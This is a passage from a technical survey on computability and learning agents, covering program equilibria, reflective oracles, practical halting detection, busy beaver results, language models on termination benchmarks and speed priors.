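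For each program that halts on input 0, de Blanc constructs an environment that reproduces the data so far and then gives the agent perceptions whose utility is at least the program's output. The probabilities of these environments shrink as the program's number *n* grows, but de Blanc assumes they have a computable positive lower bound, such as 2⁻ⁿ. *B* therefore exceeds the reciprocal of this bound infinitely often, and each time it does, some environment's utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1. Because the expected utility sum contains infinitely many such terms, it cannot converge to a finite value.

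A prior that shrinks faster does not help if it still has a computable lower bound of this kind. More data do not help either, because each of these environments fits everything the agent has seen. The environments also do not depend on the agent's actions, so they contribute the same infinite amount to every policy, and the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. If utility is unbounded below as well as above, the expectation is undefined. De Blanc questions the assumption that an agent cares only about its perceptions, since people care about their families and not just about perceiving them. AIXI's values are bounded, so each environment contributes at most its own weight and the sum is always finite.

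## Predicting other agents and oneself

An agent may share its environment with other agents that are trying to predict it. The agent's theory of such an environment is a program that includes another agent's program, which may in turn include a theory of the first agent.

### Two programs that simulate each other

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) discusses Matching Pennies, a game in which two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the players are programs X and Y, and each can read the other's text. X runs Y to find out what Y will choose, and then chooses the same. Y runs X, and then chooses the opposite.

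To predict Y's choice, X simulates Y, but the simulated Y simulates X, which simulates Y, and so on. Each simulation waits for the result of the next, so none ever makes a choice and neither X nor Y halts. More computing time does not help, because there is no last simulation to return an answer.

Faster simulation would not fix the problem in this game. If X is certain to choose heads and Y can predict this, Y will choose tails, but then X should have chosen tails too. Fallenstein and colleagues note that a halting oracle doesn't help either if both players have one, because it cannot in general predict programs that use it. The game theorist Ken Binmore concluded in the 1980s that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it is also playing against them.

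In the prisoner's dilemma, accurate predictions are at least possible. Each player cooperates or defects, with the following payoffs.

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | 2 for each | 0 for X, 3 for Y |
| X defects | 3 for X, 0 for Y | 1 for each |

If X and Y each simulate the other and copy its action, it would be consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect. But the simulations never end, so neither outcome occurs.

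Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple repair. With a small probability *ε*, the program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each program in the chain of simulations has probability *ε* of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. The chain therefore contains 1/*ε* programs on average. With *ε* = 0.01, that is 100 programs, and the chance of more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies that action, so both players cooperate.

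The program is also hard to exploit. With *ε* = 0.01, an opponent that always defects gets 3 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.02, while an opponent that always cooperates gets 2. For any *ε* below one half, the opponent's payoff rises with its probability of cooperating. Two copies of the program therefore form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only its own program (Oesterheld, 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*).

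The repair ends the regress between two programs of this kind, but it doesn't protect X against programs that never halt in general. If the opponent is an endless loop, X gets stuck with probability 1 − *ε*. The repair also depends on each copy starting only one simulation. If each program instead ran its opponent twice whenever it didn't act at once, the number of copies would nearly double at each level, and with *ε* = 0.01 the whole process would have only about a 1% chance of ever finishing.

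Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, generalise the method to reach many more equilibria. They also prove that, unless the players share a source of random numbers, programs that simulate each other cannot reach all the equilibria that Moshe Tennenholtz found in 2004 for programs that read each other's text. Tennenholtz's programs don't use simulation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. These programs always halt, but two of them defect if their texts differ even trivially.

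### Searching for a proof instead

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

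Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. Let *φ* be the statement that both cooperate. If *φ* had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate itself. Arithmetic can therefore prove that if *φ* is provable, then *φ* is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, arithmetic proves any statement for which it can prove such a conditional. So *φ* has a proof, and both programs find it. This holds even if the programs have different source code or are written in different programming languages.

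An unlimited search for a proof would run forever if no proof existed, so a FairBot that always answers needs a limit on the length of the proofs it checks. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots cooperate if the limit is large enough, but defect if it is too low for any proof. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a computer has checked the argument for this kind of cooperation.

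FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore add a condition in a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

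Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof. An opponent such as a large neural network may be easy to run, but useful theorems about its output may be very hard or impossible to prove.

### Opponents with no computable best response

If the opponent's strategy always halts and does not depend on the player's text, the player can compute the opponent's next action without regress. In a repeated game, the player may still be unable to compute a best response, a strategy that does at least as well against this opponent as any other. *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knoblauch, 1994) proves this for players who care about their long-run average payoff, and *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame) proves it for players who discount later rounds.

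*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) gives a construction that works for many games. In a version for the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent expects cooperation in ordinary rounds but uses rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as tests. In round 2ᵗ, the player's action counts as an answer to a question about program *t* run on its own number.

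| Program *t* on input *t* | Correct action in round 2ᵗ |
|---|---|
| Halts with output 0 | Cooperate |
| Halts with any other output | Defect |
| Never halts | Either |

The opponent does not know the correct answers in advance, so it cooperates while running each of these programs a little further every round. If a program halts and shows that a past answer was wrong, or if the player ever defects in an ordinary round, the opponent defects forever. Each round requires only finitely many steps, so the opponent's strategy is computable.

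A player who always answered correctly would never be punished and would average 2 in the long run, since the tests are too rare to affect the average (there are 19 in the first million rounds). No strategy does better, because a punished player averages at most 1, so a best response exists.

No program can play it. Suppose the player's strategy is computable. Then some program can take any number *t*, simulate the game up to round 2ᵗ, and output 0 if the player defects in that round and 1 if the player cooperates. This program has a number, *k*. If the player defects in round 2ᵏ, program *k* outputs 0 on input *k*, so the correct action was to cooperate. If the player cooperates, the program outputs 1, so the correct action was to defect. In either case, the opponent eventually discovers the mistake, and the player's long-run average falls to at most 1.

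A computable player thus loses half the available payoff even if it has the opponent's complete text and unlimited time between rounds. But the loss may come extremely late, because *k* can be huge and round 2ᵏ is far later. For players who discount the future, Nachbar and Zame's theorem rules out only a computable exact best response. A player who knows the opponent's strategy can still compute an *ε*-optimal response, as an agent that knows its environment can.

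Dargaj and Simonsen report a result by Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang that some polynomial-time strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no computable response that is even approximately optimal from some point on. By contrast, Nachbar and Zame note that if the opponent is a finite automaton, some finite automaton is a best response and a Turing machine can find it.

Dargaj and Simonsen also determine which games allow such an opponent when the player's goal is a high long-run average payoff. The player's highest possible payoff in a single round must be greater than the payoff the opponent can limit them to. Rock-paper-scissors does not meet this condition, because every action has a reply that beats it. A player can compute the opponent's next action and play the winning reply in every round, so the opponent has no way to punish them.

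### Theories that include the other players

So far the player has known the opponent's program. Usually a player has to learn how its opponent behaves, and a Bayesian player does this by giving prior weights to possible strategies. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that in an infinitely repeated game, such players eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, provided each gives some positive weight, called a grain of truth, to the strategies the others use.

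Predicting other players is difficult because they are also choosing their best strategies, based on their own theories of how others will play. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe that everyone's strategy comes from the class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, its best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class. But if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last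 action, to the class, the best response may fall outside it.

The class of all computable strategies has the same defect. Like AIXI, a player who gives every computable strategy positive weight has, in general, no computable best response. If two copies of AIXI played each other, each would face an opponent that none of its computable theories describes. Letting strategies use a halting oracle doesn't solve the problem, because best responses would then, in general, require a stronger oracle. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy positive weight.

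### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Fallenstein and colleagues avoided this problem with a reflective oracle. Given a program M that may flip coins and a fraction *p*, the oracle answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. M may consult the same oracle, so some questions are about the oracle's own answers. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

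This permission defeats the diagonal argument. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 on yes and 1 on no. If the oracle answered yes less than half the time, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes always. If it answered yes more than half the time, it would have to answer no always. The oracle must therefore answer yes exactly half the time. M then outputs 1 with probability one half, and both answers are allowed.

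The original rules covered only programs that halt with probability 1. Leike and colleagues extended them to programs that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never halts with probability 0.2.

| Is M's probability of outputting 1 greater than *p*? | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| *p* below 0.3 | Yes |
| *p* between 0.3 and 0.5 | Yes, no or random |
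| *p* above 0.5 | No |

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the stricter version, in which the oracle's answers switch from yes to no at a single point between 0.3 and 0.5. If that point is 0.4, every program that consults the oracle will treat M as if it output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The oracle has divided the missing probability in the same way for all of them.

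At position 27, the oracle must predict a 0 for D, but it may give any prediction for C, including a 0. An agent with this oracle never has to wait for a prediction, but it can't tell from the predictions whether C will halt. In this respect the oracle resembles those that complete partial programs.

Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle can be limit computable. They build the oracle from finite tables, where table *k* contains approximate answers to the first *k* questions. A program tests whether a table is consistent so far by running the machines in those questions for *k* steps. It extends the tables that pass and backtracks when it reaches a dead end, and in the limit the tables converge to a reflective oracle.

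Reflective oracles cannot in general decide halting. If they could, a machine with a limit computable reflective oracle could use the oracle's answers about halting to calculate how the oracle would respond to a question about that same machine, and then do the opposite. Because the machine would use no randomness, the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong.

### Playing with a shared oracle

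To choose between two actions, an agent can ask the oracle which has the higher expected payoff and take it. In Matching Pennies, if Y chose heads more than half the time, the oracle would have to tell X to choose heads. It would then have to tell Y to choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out everything except each player choosing heads exactly half the time, the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to questions about exact ties. Such ties were an obstacle when an agent had to compute its own best action, but here no agent has to detect them.

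Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle with which the agents play it. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma they both defect, because defecting gives each agent a higher payoff whatever the other does.

A shared reflective oracle solves the grain of truth problem. Programs with the oracle can compute a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy. A program can list all of these strategies, because the oracle completes any program that fails to answer. The class also contains a mixture of its strategies and a best response to that mixture. Wyeth and colleagues use this to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, so Bayesian players in a known repeated game eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium.

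Bayesian agents that do not know the game may explore too little, as AIXI may, so Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling. Each agent picks one theory at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that theory for a while, and then picks again. With this method, the probability that each player's strategy is within *ε* of a best response approaches 1 in any computable game. The players do not need to know at the start that other players exist, and all their strategies can be limit computable.

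Earlier impossibility theorems do not apply, because they make assumptions that this class violates. John Nachbar's theorems require, roughly, that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contain a deterministic one that always takes an action the original might well have taken. But a strategy that uses the oracle can, in round *t*, do the opposite of what the *t*-th machine is expected to do, and no deterministic strategy in the class can match it in every round. Dean Foster and Peyton Young's theorem adds an arbitrary small real number to each payoff, which removes exact ties, so rational players stop randomising. The class contains only countably many strategies, so it cannot represent most such payoffs.

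The result does not guarantee a good outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that two players using Thompson sampling might not cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting forever is also an equilibrium.

A more serious limitation is that all players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this critical assumption is hard to justify, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Limit computability does not remove the problem, because players who stop approximating the oracle at different stages may rely on inconsistent answers.

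### Predicting one's own output

The assumption is easier to accept when an agent predicts only itself. Wyeth and colleagues apply their method to Self-AIXI, a proposed agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. It uses a mixture of possible policies to predict these actions as if they were someone else's, then chooses its current action based on the predictions. Its beliefs make sense only if its own policy is among those it considers possible, and reflective oracles provide a class of policies for which this is true.

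Without an oracle, a program that tries to find its next output by running itself faces the same regress as X and Y. Even a program that avoids the regress cannot always predict its output early. Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008) argue in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* that if a universal machine needs at least 1,000 steps to produce a certain output, whatever program it runs, it cannot predict that output in 999 steps, because the prediction would itself produce the output. A universal predictor therefore cannot predict the results of its own most efficient computations before they finish. The argument leaves open whether a faster machine could predict a slower one, and a program can still predict itself in easy cases, as A could by always predicting 0.

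Self-prediction can also fail because the agent reacts to the prediction. Calude and colleagues quote the logician Kurt Gödel as saying that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a "mischievous person" who learned it could act to contradict it. Gödel concluded that no mischievous person would ever learn the theory. The argument about running time applies even to a machine that is not designed to contradict its own predictions.

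Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* proves that no physical computer can correctly predict the behavior of every other system before it happens, even if the computer is infinitely fast or can solve problems that no Turing machine can. A computer here is any part of the physical world that we can give a question and later read an answer from.

The proof assumes that the universe contains two such computers, that we can set each one's input independently of the other's, and that we can ask each about the other's output. We then ask the first whether the second will answer yes, and the second whether the first will answer no. If both are right, the first answers yes exactly when the second does, and the second answers yes exactly when the first answers no. These conditions contradict each other, so at least one computer is wrong.

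Wolpert also shows that two computers cannot both accept every possible yes-or-no question about each other's output. If one has ten possible outputs, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such questions about it. The other computer's output must include the question it is answering, so it needs at least 1,024 possible outputs. There are then at least 2¹⁰²⁴ questions about that computer, far more than the first computer's ten outputs can represent. The prediction theorem therefore covers only questions that each machine can accept. It does not apply to a computer so powerful that no equal could exist elsewhere in the universe, and it does not establish how often a computer must be wrong.

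## How well halting can be judged in practice

The theorems about halting and prediction prove that every general method fails on some program, but they don't show how often it fails on the programs people encounter in practice. They also concern methods that must always answer "halts" or "does not halt". A tester that may also answer "unknown" need never be wrong, since it can give that answer even about *q*, the program built to contradict it. Its practical usefulness depends on how many programs it answers "unknown" for.

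### Waiting rules

The simplest way to judge whether a program halts is to run it for a while and, if it is still running, guess that it never will. Among the halting programs of a given length, one runs longest, and waiting that long would always give the right answer. But no program can compute this waiting time for every length. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008), Calude and Stay therefore looked for a computable waiting time after which a program that is still running is unlikely to halt.

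Their argument uses the running time itself. If a program of *N* bits halts after *t* steps, then a program at most *c* bits longer can run it, count the steps and print *t*. (The constant *c* can be as small as 2.) Most large numbers have no description that short, so *N*-bit programs can stop at only a few of them. Suppose a program has already run for *T* steps, where

*T* > 2²ᴺ⁺²ᶜ⁺¹ + 1 and *T* > 2 to the power (2 + 5 × 2ᵏ).

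Then the share of times beyond the first bound at which it can stop is less than 2⁻ᵏ.

For a 20-bit program with *c* = 2, the first bound is about 35 trillion steps, or ten hours at a billion steps per second. That is enough for a share of one in eight, but for one in sixteen the second bound applies, and it requires 153 million years at the same speed. A cruder count gives a much lower bound. There are only 2²⁰ programs of 20 bits and each stops at most once, so they can stop at no more than one in sixteen of the first 2²⁴ steps.

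Both waiting times still grow exponentially with the length of the program, so Calude and Stay call it hopeless to apply their method to most interesting conjectures. They mention a 3,484-bit program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program halts only if the conjecture is false, and the first bound for it is more than 10²⁰⁹⁹ steps.

Halting can be probable even if stopping times are rare, because a program needs only one of them. To get a probability, Calude and Stay assume that running times follow some computable distribution. For one such distribution, the chance that a program will still halt falls below 2⁻ᵏ once it has run for *k* steps plus a constant. If the constant is 3, the chance is below one in a thousand after thirteen steps. An agent that gave up on D at position 27 after thirteen steps would do so 98 steps too early.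 The low probability comes from the assumed distribution, and the agent can learn very little about D from it.

The threshold also depends on the choice of machine. Calude and Stay point out that one can build a universal machine on which a one-bit program tests a famous conjecture. The threshold is then very small, although the conjecture is no easier to settle.

### Results about most programs

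*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) describes a tester that can decide whether a program halts for almost all Turing machines of one common kind. These machines have a tape with a left end, and the head falls off if it moves left from the first square. The tester runs a machine with *n* states for at most *n* steps and gives an answer if the machine halts or falls off before repeating a state. As *n* grows, the proportion of machines for which it gives an answer approaches 100%.

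The proof treats the machine's table of instructions as random. If *n* is large, nearly every state the machine enters early on is new, so its next move is as likely to be left as right. The head therefore moves like a random walk, and a random walk that starts at the end of a tape eventually steps off it with probability 1. Almost all the machines the tester decides fall off the tape, and Hamkins and Miasnikov count falling off as not halting.

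The head cannot fall off a tape that is endless in both directions. Hamkins and Miasnikov admit that it is unsatisfactory for the result to depend on such a detail. For two-way tapes, they prove only that a tester can settle at least 13.5% (1/*e*²) of machines, the share with no instruction that leads to halting.

Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, reach the opposite conclusion for a different kind of machine. They call a universal machine optimal if its shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one in any other programming language. On an optimal machine, every tester gives a wrong answer or no answer for at least a fixed positive share of the programs of up to *n* bits, for all large enough *n*. The share may depend on the tester.

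The reason is that the number of halting programs of up to *n* bits has no description much shorter than *n* bits. Anyone who knew this number could run all the programs until that many had halted, collect their outputs, and name a string that none of them produces, which therefore takes more than *n* bits to describe. If a tester failed on only one program in 2ᵈ, its answers would give the number to within about 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ, and roughly *n* − *d* further bits would correct the error. For large *d*, that description would be too short. Bienvenu and colleagues prove the same for testers that flip coins.

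On some optimal machines, a tester that never gives a wrong answer can leave an arbitrarily small share of programs unsettled at infinitely many program lengths. This is impossible on optimal machines that meet a stricter condition on how programs translate between languages.

None of these results gives a failure rate for ordinary software, because people do not write programs by picking a random table or string of bits. The results do show that "most programs" has no meaning until someone specifies a language and a way of counting programs.

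### All machines with five states

Researchers can avoid choosing a distribution by determining whether each program up to a certain size halts. Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002) did this in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* for every program of up to 84 bits on one universal register machine. They ran each program for up to 100 instructions and proved that those still running would never halt.

The best-known project to judge halting in practice concerns the busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols takes when it starts on a blank tape. Anyone who knows *S*(*n*) can tell whether any such machine halts from a blank tape by running it for *S*(*n*) steps, so no program can compute *S* for all *n*. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen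 Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum.

An online collaboration proved it in 2024 with the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables, but many differ only in instructions that the machine never uses. The proof therefore starts with an empty table and adds an instruction only when a run needs one. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, which a series of methods sorted as follows.

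| Method | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Run the machine and look for a loop | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Find a closed set, described by short strings on the tape | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Find a closed set, described by repeated blocks | 6,577 | 0 |
| Check a closed set, described by an automaton | 40 | 0 |
| Run the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Write an individual proof | 13 | 0 |
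| Reduce the machine to one already settled | 24 | 0 |

A loop here includes a machine repeating the same moves forever, each time further along the tape, so that it never returns to exactly the same configuration.

A closed set is a collection of situations that contains the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine cannot leave in a single step. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. For the version of C that counts upwards forever, the situations in which it is counting form such a set, which proves that it never answers at position 27. The set may contain situations the machine never reaches, so one can choose a set that is easy to describe and check.

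The first two rows of the table account for all but 6,837 of the machines. Only 183 of the 48 million halting machines needed the separate long runs, so five-state machines that halt tend to do so quickly. But some that never halt look irregular for a very long time. Skelet #1, one of the thirteen machines that needed individual proofs, enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

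The whole proof runs in about 45 minutes on thirteen processor cores. According to the July 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter *TMBR*, a second proof assistant, Lean, now confirms the value. Marcelo Fornet used the language model Claude to translate most of the proof, and the last missing part was completed on 25 July.

### The six-state machines that remain

Among six-state Turing machines, the record holder halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, a tower of powers of 2 whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation. Simulating the machine step by step is also impossible, so researchers have to prove that it halts by working out how its patterns develop.

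Counted the same way, there are about 33 billion six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki's record of unsolved machines begins with 1,458,704 in May 2023 and falls to 18,560 by late May 2024. The January 2026 newsletter gives 1,314, and the August issue reports fewer than 1,000. The pace rose clearly in September, which that month's issue attributes largely to AI solvers. As of 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 unsolved machines if equivalent ones count once, and 1,303, or about one in 25 million, if they count separately.

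Some of the remaining machines may be extremely hard to decide. The best known is Antihydra, which Blanchard and colleagues describe by a rule much like the Collatz rule in D. The rule starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number *x* by 3*x*/2 and an odd one by (3*x* − 1)/2, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

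If even and odd numbers come up like fair coin flips, Antihydra is almost certain never to halt once the even numbers have built up a lead. Blanchard and colleagues put the probability that it ever halts at about 4.84 × 10 to the power −224,394,395. This estimate is better founded than a general waiting rule because it is based on how this particular program behaves. It is still not a proof, and they warn that similar models have predicted that certain machines would definitely halt, when researchers later proved that those machines never do.

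Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of *S*(6). The prediction is partly a joke, given what happened to Brady's. A proof would at least have to determine whether Antihydra halts.

### Termination provers and language models

Software engineers usually want to know whether a program halts on every input, a property called totality. An automatic termination prover can often prove that it does by finding a quantity that falls at every pass through a loop and can't fall forever. To show that a program may run forever, the prover searches for a state or set of states that keeps recurring. If neither search succeeds, it returns "unknown".

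*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) compares termination provers with language models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 software verification competition. About two thirds of the programs always halt. PROTON was the top prover, followed by UAutomizer and AProVE. It searches for recurring loop states and, when it finds none, relies on termination checks that Sultan and colleagues call high-confidence.

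The competition penalizes wrong answers heavily. A system gets 2 points for correctly answering "halts", and 1 for correctly answering "does not halt" if it also supplies a valid witness, which is a description of an endless run that a checker can confirm. "Unknown" scores 0, as does a correct "does not halt" with an invalid witness. A system loses 16 points for wrongly answering "does not halt" and 32 for wrongly answering "halts". Answering "halts" therefore has a higher expected score than "unknown" only if the probability that the program halts is more than 94%.

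Sultan and colleagues asked each model ten times and counted the answer as "unknown" unless all definite answers agreed.

| Model | Score | No unanimous answer | Valid witness, when "does not halt" was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 8% | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 22% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 23% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 30% | 27.3% |

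GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition, behind PROTON. Much of the weaker models' scores comes from the vote. With a single answer, Qwen3-32B scores only 225 and GPT-4o scores −5,145. The comparison is uneven because the provers ran under strict limits on time and memory and the models did not. Both leading models date from 2025, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

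The models failed most often on the witnesses. Even the best models supplied a valid one for only about two in five of the programs they correctly judged not to halt. Most of the invalid witnesses were correctly formatted but described runs that the checker rejected. Scores also fell as programs got longer. GPT-5's remaining errors were concentrated in programs with several threads running at once, while it made almost none on simple loops, arrays and recursion.

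The models did better with a simpler kind of witness, a formula for the inputs on which the program runs forever. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right formula 87% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 80% for the competition's format. On 40 programs whose conditions involved products or squares, it scored 77%, mainly because it overlooked a condition checked before the loop or gave only some of the inputs.

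An agent choosing between theories can use such a model to decide which programs are worth waiting for. But a correct label without a valid witness gives the agent no way to check it, and the models did not have to prove their "halts" answers. People also contributed the benchmark's programs to test verification tools, not to defeat language models.

### "No general test" and "this program cannot be checked"

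Turing's theorem rules out a general method for deciding halting, but it does not imply that any particular program is impossible to check. Every tester fails on some program, and that program can differ from one tester to the next. For example, each of the 181,385,789 five-state machines now has a proved answer.

A more careful version of the claim is that nobody could prove the right answer for some particular program. This can be true relative to a given set of axioms. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove this. The proof is immediate if the consistency of ZF is added as an axiom. Citing the halting problem isn't enough to show that a given set of axioms cannot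 prove whether a particular program halts. That requires an argument about that program and those axioms.

Halting can also be undecidable for a single program when its input varies. No method can determine for every input whether a universal machine halts, because its inputs include all other programs. One can still determine whether it halts on many individual inputs.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (preprint 2016, journal publication 2021) that strict containment of a superintelligent AI is infeasible. They assume that the AI includes a universal program whose input may be as complex as the state of the world, so guaranteeing its safety would require simulating that program. Melo and colleagues, in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), agree that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned,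 meaning that its outputs meet a given standard. They propose instead to build models from components already proved aligned, and to require that the models always halt. Theirs seems the better reading of the theorem, because developers choose which systems to build and need a proof only for those. The halting problem does not settle whether developers can find such proofs for large neural networks.

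## Agents that limit running time or demand proofs

An agent can avoid having to judge arbitrary programs by using as theories only programs that meet a time limit or come with a proof. But if the agent is computable and always answers, Putnam's construction still gives a computable pattern that it cannot learn. The known designs differ in which patterns they miss and how much computing time they need.

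### Sharing time among all programs

Suppose two programs might solve a problem, and the agent does not know which is faster or whether both halt. If it runs them in turns, it needs at most about twice as long as the faster one would need alone, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains. In 1973 Leonid Levin extended this idea to all programs. Levin search, or universal search, gives each program of *l* bits 2⁻ˡ of the available time and stops when some program finds a solution that passes a check.

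*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version for an ordinary computer. In phase *i*, this version runs each program of length *l* ≤ *i* bits for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps. If A, B, C and D have the codes 0, 10, 110 and 1110, as in the mixture M, they get the following numbers of steps.

| Phase | A (1 bit) | B (2 bits) | C (3 bits) | D (4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
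| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 13 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 512 |

Suppose the agent is looking for a program that prints twenty-seven zeros. A needs 27 steps, so it succeeds in phase 6, after the search has taken 83 steps in total. Without A, D would succeed in phase 13, because it needs 387 steps. The search would then take 7,040 steps, about 18 times as many as running D alone. C loops forever, but it uses only its allowance in each phase, so the agent never has to find out whether it halts.

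If Levin search runs all programs in parallel, it takes at most 2ˡ times as long as any *l*-bit program needs to solve the problem and have its solution checked. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) also describes a simpler schedule. It runs program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Later programs get very little time, but the simple schedule is slower than Levin search by at most a constant factor, because Levin search is itself one of the programs on the list.

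The factor 2ˡ does not grow with the size of the problem, but it can be enormous. For a 100-bit program, it is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem or predicting the Higgs boson?*, concedes that this notion of optimal search completely ignores constant factors, and concludes that people must have efficient and fairly universal guessing methods built in.

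Levin search also needs a solution that the agent can check, but the agent cannot check a prediction before the next value arrives. It can check only whether a program reproduces the data so far. If A were not available, a search after twenty-six zeros would find C in phase 8 and stop, although C has no output at position 27.

To avoid this, the agent can search for a program that prints all the data and one further value. Such a program always exists, since a program can store the data as plain text, so the search always ends with a prediction. But a program that stores *n* values is roughly *n* bits long, and the search reaches it after roughly 2ⁿ steps. If the true program is short but needs far more than 2ⁿ steps to print *n* values, the search ends before that program has printed them, so the agent cannot learn the pattern except by luck.

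### Speed priors

The phase in which a program succeeds is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, rounded up. For twenty-seven zeros, this sum is 5.75 for A and 12.6 for D, so A succeeds in phase 6 and D in phase 13. A speed prior turns a sum of this kind into a probability, giving slow programs lower probabilities.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike analysed it and a variant of their own in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). In M, a program of *l* bits that prints the data adds 2⁻ˡ to the data's probability. In the variant it adds 2⁻ˡ/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps the program takes to print the data. In Schmidhuber's prior it adds 2⁻²ˡ/*t*, up to a constant factor. After twenty-six zeros, the remaining programs have these shares.

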